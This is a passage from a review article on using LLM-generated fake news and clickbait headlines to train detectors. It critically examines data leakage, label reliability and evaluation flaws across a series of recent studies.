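Adding more generated data seems to improve results on the first test all the way up to 90%, but anything above 10% worsens results on ordinary news. The two columns come from different detectors, but Sittar and colleagues report that the drop on ordinary news occurred with every detector and every set of features they tried. It averaged 7.1% for the traditional classifiers. They conclude that the detectors learned patterns specific to the generated fakes.

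BERT scores 0.432 at three different shares. The most likely explanation is that training failed and BERT gave every article the same label. The small gain at 10% is also uncertain, because the paper reports the same 0.789 for both kinds of test.

### More languages and shorter texts

A preprint from the same institute, *Fake News Detection Through LLM-Driven Text Augmentation Across Media and Languages* (2026), covers headlines, tweets and articles in five languages. The models mostly write new fakes instead of altering true articles, and they match a statistical profile of existing fakes that includes length, punctuation, vocabulary and topics. Filters check the language, length and similarity to known fakes, and people spot-check for realism. These checks give less assurance that a text is false than comparing it with a true original would.

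The experiment with headlines went badly at first. The generator exaggerated the typical features of fake headlines by a factor of 2.5 to 4. A simple classifier trained on the original headlines caught 66.9% of the fakes, but one trained on the exaggerated headlines caught 0.2%. Accuracy fell only from 0.814 to 0.751, because three quarters of the headlines were real.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write more restrained headlines. These were close in length to the human-written fakes (10.3 words compared with 11.1), but 35.0% of them were questions, compared with 13.4% of the human-written ones. Random oversampling, which repeats existing fakes until the classes are balanced, still performed better in the preprint's summary table. Averaged over several classifiers, F1 on fake headlines was 0.648 with oversampling and 0.518 with generated headlines.

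Accuracy was highest on the tweets, where it rose from 87.5% to 98.5% across versions of the training data. The test consisted of 200 generated tweets, half in the style of real news and half in the style of fake news. The classifier can therefore separate two styles of generated tweet, but it may do much worse on tweets that people wrote.

For the multilingual test, the researchers removed 500 fakes from a balanced collection and had GPT-4 Turbo write 500 replacements, 100 each in English, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Vietnamese. The preprint reports the result inconsistently. According to its text, generated articles were slightly better than oversampling, with an accuracy of 0.938, but its tables list 0.938 for oversampling and 0.928 for generated articles. Both methods improved on the 0.917 from the unbalanced data. In the tables, the largest gain from generated articles is in Swahili,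 from 0.801 to 0.899, while English fell from 0.928 to 0.907.

The test sets may have inflated these scores. The preprint describes a fixed test set, separated before any balancing. But its largest test set has 992 articles, exactly a fifth of the 4,960 in the oversampled collection. That suggests the researchers split the data after copying the fakes, which would have put some of the same articles in both training and test sets. If they also split the data after adding generated articles, the test set would have included some of those articles.

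In April, Sittar and Smiljanic (2026) published a version under the same title that reverses what the March preprint's tables showed about oversampling. They report that generated examples raised recall on fakes from 0.57 to 0.86 in one imbalanced case, made almost no difference on balanced data, and did better than oversampling, which "significantly degrades results". The revised experiments may be sounder, but the advantage over oversampling needs replication before anyone building a detector relies on it.

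### MegaFake

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *MegaFake*, produced a much larger dataset by combining several ways of generating fakes. Each has a justification from social psychology or literary theory:

| Type of fake | What the model does | Theory behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep's clothing | Rewrites fake news soberly or true news luridly | Readers take style as a signal of a source's qualities |
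| Content manipulation | Changes events, statements or numbers in a true article | People who skim judge by surface cues and miss small changes |
| Information blending | Merges a true and a fake article on similar subjects | Readers uneasy about conflicting information may accept all of it |
| Narrative generation | Writes an article from a short message | A story persuades through its events and the way it is told |

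The dataset also has two types of machine-written true news, polished articles and summaries of two articles, so machine writing appears under both the true and fake labels. The theories are mainly a way to organise the prompts. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether readers respond to the four types as the theories predict.

The dataset has 170,791 texts, 129,085 fake and 41,706 legitimate, all derived from the GossipCop and PolitiFact collections. The paper gives these counts for each of two generators, GLM and Llama, but its breakdown shows that they are the totals for both together.

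Some of the labels are doubtful. For the "sheep's clothing" type, the models rewrote true stories in a sensational tone and were told to keep the meaning, yet the results are labelled fake. Judging by the numbers, about three quarters of the GossipCop texts of this type probably began as true stories. SheepDog and AdStyle keep the label "real" for such rewrites, to stop detectors from relying on tone.

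The quality checks don't establish whether the texts labelled fake were false. An automatic check for unintended changes found problems in 9.23% of the texts, but it didn't cover content manipulation and narrative generation, the two types most likely to contain new falsehoods. People reviewed 1,708 texts and found 96% fluent and nearly 99% free of toxic language, but the reported criteria don't include falsity.

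Wang and colleagues compared MegaFake with seven other generated datasets, including those from SheepDog and from Das and Dodge. They trained ten detectors on 2,000 examples from each dataset, so that size couldn't explain the results. MegaFake gave the best F1 each time. With DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, its F1 was 0.903, compared with 0.871 for the next best dataset. With BERT the lead was smaller, 0.891 to 0.882.

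The test set was about 3,000 items from Su and colleagues' data, which is partly machine-written, so the comparison doesn't show which dataset is best for detecting human-written fakes. Su and colleagues also started from GossipCop, as MegaFake did, so MegaFake may have had an advantage in subject matter and may have shared some stories with the test set.

Another result makes the high scores puzzling. When the researchers trained DeBERTa on 1,000 MegaFake examples and tested it on the rest of MegaFake, its F1 was only about 0.65, and it needed around 20,000 examples to pass 0.90. It would be odd for a detector to reach 0.903 on another group's data after training on only 2,000 examples.

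The results on human-written news were poor. Six encoders trained on the GossipCop part of MegaFake and tested on the original GossipCop articles had accuracies between 0.499 and 0.520, where guessing would score 0.5. The same six scored 0.521 to 0.536 on PolitiFact. Three larger language models had a higher accuracy on PolitiFact, about 0.61, but missed more than 99% of the fakes.

Wang and colleagues point to differences in writing. MegaFake's fake articles average 23.1 words per sentence, compared with 15.4 in the human-written ones, and 2.1% of their words are emotional, compared with 5.4% in the human-written ones. These differences probably matter, but the doubtful labels could also have contributed.

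### A Ukrainian corpus with editors

In *Hybrid method for building a balanced Ukrainian-language news corpus* (2026), Sobchuk, Krushelnytskyi and colleagues relied more on human review. They collected about 20,000 articles published between 2022 and 2025 by Ukrainian outlets such as BBC News Ukraine and Bihus.info, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 model to write about as many fakes. The prompt specified a tone, style, topic and type of deception, with real people and institutions in fictional situations, so the fakes weren't altered versions of particular articles.

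Two of the researchers checked the trusted articles for accuracy and journalistic style. Each read a different half, about 10,000 articles, so their agreement can't be measured. Reviewers also read the fakes and removed those that were implausible, illogical, artificially worded or in the wrong style. Falsehood was not one of the criteria, although two of the four types of deception, propaganda and emotional influence, can work with true facts.

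A detector trained on 80% of the corpus labelled 99.25% of the remaining 8,249 articles correctly. Sobchuk and colleagues take this as evidence of the corpus's quality. But people wrote every trusted article and Gemini wrote every fake, so a detector could get the same score by recognising Gemini's writing style or the trusted outlets' house styles. The researchers removed some obvious clues, such as links and capital letters, but they didn't test the detector on fakes written by people.

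*AzFakeNews* (2026) has the same weakness. It combines 3,000 real Azerbaijani articles with 782 fakes written by Llama, and its detector reached 91.03% accuracy. Labelling every article real would reach about 79% if the test set had the same mix.

Detection is much harder when the fakes are mostly human-written. Each fake in PropaNews's test set is a real newspaper report with a sentence or two replaced or added, and RoBERTa classified 69.8% of the test articles correctly.

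## Experiments with generated clickbait headlines

Because clickbait can be entirely true, a language model can turn an ordinary headline into clickbait by rewording it. Detector developers can generate training examples from the huge supply of ordinary headlines without a fact-checker. Someone still has to confirm that each new headline is clickbait, and the studies that use language models mostly skip that step.

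### Before large language models

In *Deep Headline Generation for Clickbait Detection* (2018), Shu, Wang and colleagues trained a program to write a plain or clickbait headline for a given article. Each article in their data had only one headline, so the program had no examples of the same story in both styles.

The SHG system compresses the first 100 words of an article into a vector of 64 numbers. A second network turns that vector, plus a code for the style, into a headline of up to 25 words. Three classifiers guide the training. One predicts the headline's style, and another checks whether the headline belongs to the article. The third classifies headlines as real or generated, and the generator is trained to produce headlines that it classifies as real.

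The generated headlines were crude. For an article about a Canadian politician who wanted a terrorism inquiry into a pie-throwing incident, SHG generated the clickbait headline "here s the results from a pie throw".

Shu and colleagues tested SHG's generated headlines as training data on two collections. The first, of professional headlines, has 5,000 clickbait headlines from sites such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy and 16,933 plain ones from Wikinews. The second has 4,883 clickbait and 16,150 ordinary tweets from the 2017 clickbait competition. They trained seven older types of classifier, such as decision trees and SVMs, with and without the generated clickbait. Adding it raised AUC by 0.007 to 0.025 on the professional headlines, where starting values were about 0.9, and by 0.011 to 0.063 on the tweets, where they were 0.62 to 0.67. Clickbait from a different generator, SeqGAN, lowered every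 score.

Adding more of SHG's clickbait didn't reliably help. The researchers suggest that 10% or 20% of it is usually enough, and one classifier got worse on the professional headlines as they added more. They don't describe a validation set for choosing the amount, so the best results may be partly due to selection on the test set. They also don't establish whether the generator had trained on the test headlines.

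SHG's headlines were easier to classify than real ones. Classifiers trained on real tweets had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 on SHG's versions, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 on real test tweets. The generator probably exaggerated the differences between the styles.

A year later, Le, Shu and colleagues compared machine-written clickbait with clickbait written by people in *5 Sources of Clickbaits You Should Know!*. They gave 85 crowd workers and 125 journalism students a definition of clickbait and asked them to write headlines for the same 200 articles. The workers wrote 778 headlines and the students wrote 785. The machine-written headlines came from two variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that learn to compress headlines into vectors and reconstruct them, and can then generate headlines from new vectors. The VAEs learned only from the clickbait in the training set. Each generated between 7,656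 and 8,962 headlines, enough to balance the clickbait and non-clickbait classes.

The researchers also tried SMOTE, an older method that creates artificial examples by interpolating between the feature vectors of real ones rather than generating text. The table gives AUC on the competition tweets. Albacore was a top-ranked detector from the 2017 competition.

| Detector | Nothing added | Crowd workers | Students | Better VAE | SMOTE |
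|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Albacore | 0.71 | – | – | 0.77 | – |

The paper's main result, a relative gain of 14.5%, is the SVM's rise from 0.65 to 0.75. SMOTE produced the same rise without any generated text, so balancing the classes may account for most of it. The generated text is more likely to explain the random forest's gain, since SMOTE barely helped there.

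Headlines written by people made little difference, except that they hurt naive Bayes, although the paper's abstract lists them among the useful sources. The comparison with VAE headlines is uneven because there were about ten times as many of those, and the VAEs had learned from the same collection that supplied the test set. Le and colleagues also looked up the five most similar training examples for each added headline. On the professional collection, 70% of these examples were real clickbait for one VAE's headlines, compared with 49% for headlines written by workers and students.

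The best classifier trained to identify the source of a piece of clickbait had an accuracy of 0.59. There were five possible sources (professional writers, social media users, crowd workers, students and a VAE), so random guessing would give 0.20. The students used longer words than the others and often gave non-political stories a political angle.

On the simpler task of telling human-written headlines from machine-written ones, the best accuracy was 0.70. Le and colleagues compare this with 0.50 for guessing, but the two groups can't have been the same size. If they had been, an accuracy of 0.70 would require an average F1 of at least 0.67, and the three classifiers that reached 0.70 had average F1 scores of only 0.59 to 0.62. One group must therefore have made up at least 60% of the headlines, so always guessing the larger group would have an accuracy of at least 0.60, and the classifiers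 beat that by at most about ten percentage points.

### Ten tactics on request

Large language models can follow instructions, so a builder can ask for a particular kind of bait. Nofar and colleagues drew up a list of ten tactics:

- curiosity gaps
- exaggeration
- emotional triggers
- sensationalism
- lists and superlatives
- ambiguous references
- direct appeals to the reader
- unfinished narratives
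- unexpected associations
- provocative questions

They took real, non-clickbait headlines from a public 2024 dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite each one several times, using one or more tactics. They labelled every rewrite as clickbait and tagged it with the tactics named in the prompt. The paper doesn't describe any check that GPT-4o had used those tactics.

One original headline reported that Meta's AI spending plans had caused its share price to slump. GPT-4o, prompted to create a curiosity gap, wrote "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" The new headline still names the company, the fall in its shares and the cause, so it might not qualify as clickbait under a strict definition based on withheld information, even though it sounds like clickbait.

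Nofar and colleagues trained BERT on their dataset and compared it with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they only prompted. BERT's F1 was 0.91, and the prompted models scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The other published scores imply very different shares of clickbait in the test data, which suggests that these F1 scores aren't comparable.

Let s be that share, A accuracy, P precision and R recall. The detector misses s(1 − R) of all headlines, and it wrongly flags sR(1/P − 1). Together these make up all its errors, 1 − A. Solving for s gives:

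s = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

For BERT, this is 0.09 / (1 + 0.93/0.89 − 1.86), or about 0.49.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied share of clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 49% |
| GPT-4o, no examples in prompt | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 16% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 11% |
| Gemini, no examples | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 12% |
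| Gemini, with examples | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 15% |

The Gemini rows follow the paper's table. Its text reverses them and reports that examples raised Gemini's F1 from 0.46 to 0.47.

Allowing for rounding, the share of clickbait in BERT's test set could be anywhere from 44% to 54%, but not close to 16%. Even the two GPT-4o rows seem to come from different test data. F1 falls when clickbait is rarer. If the prompted models kept the same recall and wrongly flagged the same proportion of ordinary headlines, their F1 on BERT's test set would be between 0.61 and 0.69. BERT would still lead by more than 20 points, about half the published gap.

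One possible explanation is that the scores for the prompted models measure how well they identified tactics, although the paper presents all five rows as detection results. If each rewrite uses one or two of the ten tactics, 10% to 20% of the yes-or-no tactic labels would be "yes", which fits the implied shares.

BERT may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing, since GPT-4o wrote all the clickbait in its training data and none of the ordinary headlines. Nofar and colleagues report no test on clickbait written by people, so it is unclear how much of BERT's lead would remain on such headlines. Other evidence that trained detectors do better than prompted ones comes from *Click it or Leave it*, where a classifier that combined text embeddings with 15 explicit features also reached an F1 of 0.91 and outperformed prompted language models.

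### When every clickbait headline is machine-written

Two of the same researchers also worked on *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026), a project to make headlines more engaging without turning them into clickbait. It uses a detector to steer a language model away from clickbait.

The neutral headlines were Reuters headlines from the corpus that Verma audited for shortcuts. GPT-4o-mini wrote one clickbait version of each, using up to three tactics. The researchers split the Reuters headlines into training and test sets before generating the clickbait, so each headline and its clickbait version stayed in the same set. BERT separated neutral headlines from clickbait with an AUC above 0.99.

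| | Neutral | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Reuters headlines | none |
| Written by a model | none | GPT-4o-mini's rewrites |

GPT-4o-mini wrote all the clickbait headlines and Reuters all the neutral ones, so a headline's label always matches its source, as in the Ukrainian news corpus. BERT could therefore have learned to recognise clickbait, GPT-4o-mini's writing or Reuters' house style. One Reuters headline, for example, ends with "statement says", a habit of news agencies that a detector could use without learning anything about clickbait. Aperstein and colleagues call the high AUC expected, given how they built the data. They chose not to generate neutral headlines, and they report no test on human-written clickbait.

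The difference matters because the detector guides a language model as it writes headlines. BERT scores each possible next word, and the system makes words that raise the clickbait score less likely. All the candidate text is machine-written. If BERT has learned to recognise machine writing, the penalty will push headlines towards the style of Reuters, which may or may not make them less like clickbait.

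The examples printed in the paper are mixed. One original Reuters headline is about a government rift over encryption policy that a case involving Apple exposed. Without the penalty, the system wrote "What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy". With the penalty, it wrote a headline that began "Behind Closed Doors" and ended with "Encryption Secrets", which is arguably more baiting. A handful of examples can't show how well the penalty works, and Aperstein and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

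The paper also prints four examples of its training data, which show that labeling a headline with the requested tactic is unreliable.

| Tactic requested | Content of the original | GPT-4o-mini's headline | Tactic it appears to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity gap | Budget chief expects the US to hit its debt limit later | "The White House budget chief reveals shocking delay in debt limit" | Sensationalism |
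| Exaggeration | Lawsuit calls a North Carolina law still harmful | "You won't believe the impact of North Carolina's bathroom law." | Curiosity gap and direct appeal |
| Emotional trigger | Switzerland urges voters to keep a broadcasting fee | "What remains hidden about Switzerland's public broadcaster fee debate" | Curiosity gap |
| Lists or superlatives | No country will take stowaways found on a ferry | "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry" | Sensationalism and curiosity gap |

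The exaggeration example is debatable, since "you won't believe" implies a large impact. The other three don't use the requested tactic. The emotional trigger headline was supposed to cause alarm, but it only hints at something hidden. The last headline has no list or superlative. The first headline also garbles the news by changing a delay in hitting the debt limit to a "delay in debt limit".

All four headlines could still deserve the general label "clickbait". Wrong tactic labels are a bigger problem for a second BERT model, which Aperstein and colleagues trained to identify tactics. It often confused related tactics, such as emotional triggers and sensationalism. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the tactics, but wrong labels could have the same effect. Even a high score wouldn't prove that the labels were right. If GPT-4o-mini tends to answer requests for superlatives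 with "the dramatic truth behind", BERT can learn to associate that phrase with the label "lists or superlatives" and score well whether or not the label is right.

### Tests on Spanish tweets

Human-labelled headlines provide a better test of whether extra examples help. In 2025, IberLEF, an evaluation campaign for Spanish and other Iberian languages, ran a clickbait task called TA1C. The organisers supplied 2,800 labelled tweets for training and 700 for development, and kept the labels of another 700 hidden for the final test. About 28.5% of the training tweets were clickbait under a strict definition based on withheld information.

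In *ELiRF-UPV at TA1C-IberLEF 2025*, Picazo Pardo, Ahuir and Castro-Bleda (2025) compared several ways of expanding or altering the training data. Their best method was back-translation, in which translation models turned the tweets from Spanish into German, French and Polish in turn, and then back into Spanish. The researchers kept versions that differed from the original by 5 to 35 words and removed bad translations by hand, which left 1,189 new examples. The table shows F1 for the same Spanish version of RoBERTa.

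| Training data | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 0.877 | 0.790 |
| Back-translations added | 0.879 | 0.815 |
| 700 development tweets added | – | 0.803 |
| Copies with random words masked | 0.857 | 0.787 |
| 20,000 translated English tweets first | 0.864 | 0.780 |
| Names replaced by general categories | 0.845 | 0.765 |

Back-translation put the team in third place, and on the test set it helped more than adding 700 human-labelled tweets did. But the gain was only 0.002 on the development set, and the 0.025 gain on the test set corresponds to perhaps a dozen tweets.

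In *Fing-Udelar-Students Participation in TA1C at IberLEF 2025*, Díaz Cerecetto and Paiva (2025) trained the same RoBERTa model without augmentation and scored 0.778. This is 0.013 below the baseline of Picazo Pardo and colleagues, so changes in training settings alone can produce half the gain attributed to back-translation. With a larger version of RoBERTa, Díaz Cerecetto and Paiva scored 0.805 and came fourth, again without augmentation.

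*UmuTeam at TA1C 2025* (Bernal-Beltrán, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which used only the organisers' data and combined the predictions of four trained models by majority vote. One of the four was Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, but the team used it as a classifier and not to write examples.

The seventh-placed team did expand its clickbait examples by replacing words with synonyms from a list and dropping a random word from long tweets. Alcántara, Garcia Vazquez and colleagues (2025), in *CogniCIC at TA1C 2025*, report an F1 of 0.796 but no result without the extra examples, so the effect of adding them is unknown. None of these four teams trained its detector on headlines written by a prompted language model.

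### Gemini's headlines in Hebrew

Natanya and Liebeskind (2025), in *Towards better Hebrew clickbait detection*, tested generated headlines. They had about 1,400 human-labelled headlines, half of them clickbait, and used 280 as the test set. They generated examples with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, using two kinds of prompt. In one, Gemini first defined clickbait and non-clickbait, then wrote examples to fit its definitions. In the other, the researchers supplied a definition and six categories, five of clickbait and one of ordinary headlines. Gemini wrote examples for both classes, so the label couldn't be inferred from machine authorship alone.

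They compared Gemini with simpler methods, using three Hebrew versions of BERT. The table shows accuracy, with the best setting for each method.

| Added to the training data | HeBERT | AlephBERTGimel | DictaBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Gemini, its own definitions | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemini, the researchers' rules | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copies with words swapped | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
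| Copies with synonyms | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Translation into Spanish and back | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| New headlines labelled by an SVM | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Gemini's headlines gave the best result with HeBERT, the oldest and weakest of the three models. They raised its accuracy from 0.87 to 0.91, which means it classified about 11 more headlines correctly. The increase was statistically significant. But with AlephBERTGimel and DictaBERT, Gemini's headlines made no difference or lowered accuracy slightly. Switching from HeBERT to DictaBERT could give the same improvement without any generated headlines.

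Swapping words and substituting synonyms helped all three detectors, though the newer ones gained only one or two points. Some of the synonyms came from BERT models, which predicted replacements for masked words, so these methods also used language models, but only to alter existing headlines, not to write new ones.

The differences are small for a test set of this size, where one percentage point is about three headlines, and Natanya and Liebeskind found that the gains with DictaBERT were not statistically significant. They also tried each method at several settings and describe no separate validation set for choosing the setting, so the best figure for each method is probably a little too high.

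They also tried to generate examples with DictaLM 2.0, a Hebrew language model. It gave a rough definition of clickbait, but when they asked for an example, it replied that it didn't know what clickbait was. When they gave it an example and asked for a similar one, it repeated their prompt.

Human-labelled headlines in other languages were a poor substitute for Hebrew ones. A multilingual BERT scored 0.84 on the Hebrew test after training on the Hebrew data. It scored 0.75 after training on 15,000 Indonesian headlines and 0.38 after training on about 69,000 German ones, which is worse than guessing on a balanced test. Besides the difference in language, the German headlines may have been labelled using a different definition of clickbait.

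### How far people agree on clickbait

Human labels are an imperfect standard because readers disagree about what counts as clickbait. *What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues, 2025) describes CLIC, a Croatian corpus of headlines sampled from those that 30 news sites published between 2000 and 2024. Five volunteers judged each headline without seeing the article. The majority vote was "clickbait" for 1,536 of the 2,907 headlines (52.8%).

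The volunteers agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.53), with a typical pair agreeing on roughly 77% of the headlines. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the volunteers didn't see the articles and couldn't check whether a dramatic headline was justified. In the Spanish data, a tighter definition had produced much higher agreement.

CLIC also allows a fairer comparison between trained and prompted models than Nofar and colleagues made, because both kinds were tested on the same human-written headlines. BERTić, a model pretrained on Croatian and related languages, had an F1 of 0.78. The best prompted model, Mistral 7B, reached 0.73 when its prompt included examples and a description of typical clickbait features. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.30 and 0.68, depending on the prompt.

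Even an F1 of 0.73 may be only slightly better than labelling every headline clickbait. The most common class made up 55% of the test set. If that class was clickbait, as it was in the whole corpus, labelling everything clickbait would give an F1 of 0.71.

When the prompt determines the label, a generated dataset doesn't record readers' disagreement about what counts as clickbait. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites are labelled clickbait because the researchers requested clickbait, even if half of all readers would disagree. A detector's score on such data doesn't measure how well it would handle doubtful cases.

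The errors on human-written headlines suggest which cases those are. Anđelić and colleagues found that prompted models often flagged factual headlines with exclamation marks, capitals or dramatic words. One such headline announced Bayern Munich's new coach but began with the Croatian word for "sensation". The models also missed clickbait headlines that were neutral in tone but left out a crucial fact. In the Hebrew study, about a quarter of the errors made by one of the best detectors involved stock phrases such as "That's how" or punctuation such as question marks, which often led it to flag ordinary headlines.

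The printed GPT-4o-mini examples use the same obvious signals, such as "shocking" and "you won't believe". Training on more headlines like these could make a detector even more likely to flag dramatic wording, but do little to help it catch headlines that leave out information without sounding dramatic. A builder could test this by scoring the detector separately on human-written headlines of each type, before and after adding the generated headlines to its training data.

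## Experiments that vary the share of generated text

To find out how much generated text to use, researchers train the same detector several times with different amounts, score each version on the same human-written test set, and plot the score against the amount. Comparing a detector only before and after augmentation tests just one amount.

### Adding and replacing

Some researchers keep all their human-written examples and add generated ones. Others fix the size of the training set and replace human-written examples with generated ones. The table shows both designs for a starting set of 1,000 human-written examples.

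| Generated share | Adding | Replacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 human | 1,000 human |
| 50% | 1,000 human, 1,000 generated | 500 human, 500 generated |
| 90% | 1,000 human, 9,000 generated | 100 human, 900 generated |
| 100% | impossible | 1,000 generated |

A builder who adds generated text to 1,000 human-written examples until it makes up 90% of the training set still has all 1,000. A builder who reaches the same share by replacing human-written examples has only 100 left. Researchers can add generated text to test whether it improves on the data a builder already has, or replace human-written examples to measure how much human labelling the builder could have done without.

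Adding generated examples also changes more than their share of the training set. If training always makes ten passes through the data, a set of 10,000 examples gives the optimiser ten times as many updates as a set of 1,000. The source of the examples can change too. In PropaNews, the scores levelled off when Huang and McKeown added seed articles from another newspaper.

### Llama 3 in several languages

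In *Enhancing Multilingual Fake News Detection Through LLM-Based Data Augmentation*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) added generated articles to their human-written data without removing any of it. Llama 3 wrote several new articles for each original in two multilingual datasets. The researchers varied how many of these they added, which classes they added them to, and whether they picked them at random or by similarity. Their BERT-based detectors improved most clearly when they added generated articles only to the fake class, one for each original fake (an augmentation rate of 1).

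The longer follow-up, *Addressing data scarcity in multilingual fake news detection*, compares zero-shot prompts, which contain only instructions, with few-shot prompts, which also contain sample articles. F1 rose by up to 7.7 points in some languages. The most consistent gains again came from adding smaller proportions of generated text to the fake class alone.

The 7.7-point gain is the best result from many combinations of language, prompt, rate and selection method, so it is probably larger than a builder should expect. If generated text had no effect and each measured change had a random error of two points, the best of 20 results would still show a gain of almost four points on average.

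Even a low rate can put a lot of machine-written text into one class. With 1,000 real and 1,000 fake originals, a rate of 1 adds 1,000 machine-written fakes, which make up half of the fakes and a third of the whole training set. GSFND makes three rewrites of each fake, so three quarters of the available fakes are machine-written, though for both datasets its agent chose to use only some of them.

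Selecting generated articles by their similarity to the originals worked slightly better than selecting at random. Few-shot prompts also made articles more similar to the originals, but they didn't help consistently. A possible explanation is that selection mainly removes articles that went badly off topic, while few-shot prompting also makes the good articles more like texts already in the detector's training data.

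### Copies, weights and cut-offs

Doubling the number of fakes also changes the balance between the classes, and a builder can do that without a language model. Random oversampling repeats fakes from the training set. Reweighting multiplies the loss on every fake by a constant, w:

total loss = w × (sum of losses on fakes) + (sum of losses on real articles)

Including each fake twice has the same effect on this total as setting w to 2. Setting w to the number of real articles divided by the number of fakes gives the two classes equal weight. For the GossipCop split with 2,878 real articles and 1,006 fakes, w is 2.86.

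Both methods make a detector readier to answer "fake". In an ideal detector, reweighting multiplies the odds that an article is fake by w, so a probability of p becomes:

new p = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The new probability exceeds 0.5 whenever the old one exceeded 1 / (1 + w), which is 0.26 for GossipCop. The builder could therefore get the same labels by keeping the original training set and lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.26. Recall and F1 on fakes may rise a good deal even though the detector has learned nothing new about fake news. AUC would stay the same, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the articles. If generated fakes raise F1 but not AUC, the reason is probably the new class balance.

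Some detectors memorise repeated articles, so adding generated fakes, which contain new wording, could in principle work better than adding copies. The March 2026 preprint of *Fake News Detection Through LLM-Driven Text Augmentation Across Media and Languages* compares the two methods in five languages. The researchers removed 100 fakes per language, then restored the balance with either copies or articles by GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the resulting accuracy of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

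| Language | Unbalanced | Copies added | Generated fakes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.928 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| Hindi | 0.900 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| Indonesian | 0.866 | 0.918 | 0.885 |
| Swahili | 0.801 | 0.935 | 0.899 |
| Vietnamese | 0.916 | 0.923 | 0.946 |

Generated fakes raised accuracy in three languages, made no difference in Hindi and lowered it by two points in English. According to the preprint's text, they worked better than copies in Vietnamese, Hindi and Swahili, but in its table they did so only in Vietnamese and, slightly, in English. Some single-language test sets had as few as 40 articles, so one article could change accuracy by 2.5 points.

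Copying articles may also have inflated the oversampled version's score, because the researchers seem to have balanced the data before splitting it into training and test sets. About 15% of the test articles in that version would then have an exact copy in the training set. If the classifier got all of those right, its accuracy on the other test articles would be about 0.926, compared with 0.938 overall and 0.928 with generated fakes. GPT-4 Turbo would have written about 100 of the 992 test articles in the generated version, so that score doesn't measure accuracy on human-written news alone either. Leaked copies could also explain why the version published in April found oversampling harmful, although the preprint's tables had shown better results with it.

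The preprint's experiment on headlines used a much larger share of generated text. The researchers added about 11,700 generated fakes to 5,755 human-written ones, so two thirds of the fake class was machine-written. Average accuracy was 0.589 with the generated headlines and 0.741 with copies. Both were less accurate than labelling every headline real, which would have scored 0.752, but training with copies was still better for finding fakes.

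### Cheap edits against generated tweets

*Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection* (Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies a task related to fake-news detection. A classifier receives a false claim about COVID-19 and a tweet, and decides whether the tweet supports the claim, opposes it or does neither. The extra training examples keep the original class balance, so any gain must come from their text.

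Choi and colleagues started with between 100 and 5,000 human-written examples and added four times as many altered or generated ones. The amount of human-written data therefore varied, but the added share stayed at about 80%. The language models received the claim, the desired label and three examples. The other methods were back-translation through four languages, random word edits such as swaps and synonym replacements, and randomly inserted punctuation marks. The table shows F1 with 5,000 human-written examples, averaged over five runs.

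| Added to the training data | Macro-F1 | Supporting tweets | Opposing tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.773 | 0.733 | 0.718 |
| Random punctuation | 0.722 | 0.693 | 0.659 |
| Random word edits | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.724 |
| Back-translation | 0.789 | 0.758 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4o | 0.793 | 0.764 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.787 | 0.794 | 0.693 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.651 |
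| GPT-3.5 | 0.692 | 0.686 | 0.627 |

Tweets generated by GPT-4o gave the best overall results, but only by 0.004 over back-translation. Back-translation did better on opposing tweets, the smallest class at about 15% of the data. On the smaller training sets, the gains from generated tweets were inconsistent, and cheaper methods often did better. These results are evidence against the idea that generated text helps most when human examples are few.

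Choi and colleagues blame the models' safety training for part of this. GPT-3.5 refused 18.7% of the requests, Qwen 12.6%, Llama 4.6% and GPT-4o 3.8%, and the two models that refused most also gave the worst results. But the researchers filtered out the refusals, which would still have left about 16,000 extra tweets from GPT-3.5. A shortage of extra tweets can't explain why the classifier did eight points worse than it did with none, so something must have been wrong with the tweets that remained.

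Wrong labels could be part of the reason that Llama's and Qwen's tweets lowered F1 on opposing tweets. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet supporting the claim that a bowl of boiled garlic cures COVID-19. Three of the tweets supported it, but the fourth told readers that garlic isn't a cure. In the training set, that tweet would be labelled as support even though it opposes the claim. Choi and colleagues don't count how often each model made this error.

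### Replacing human-written examples

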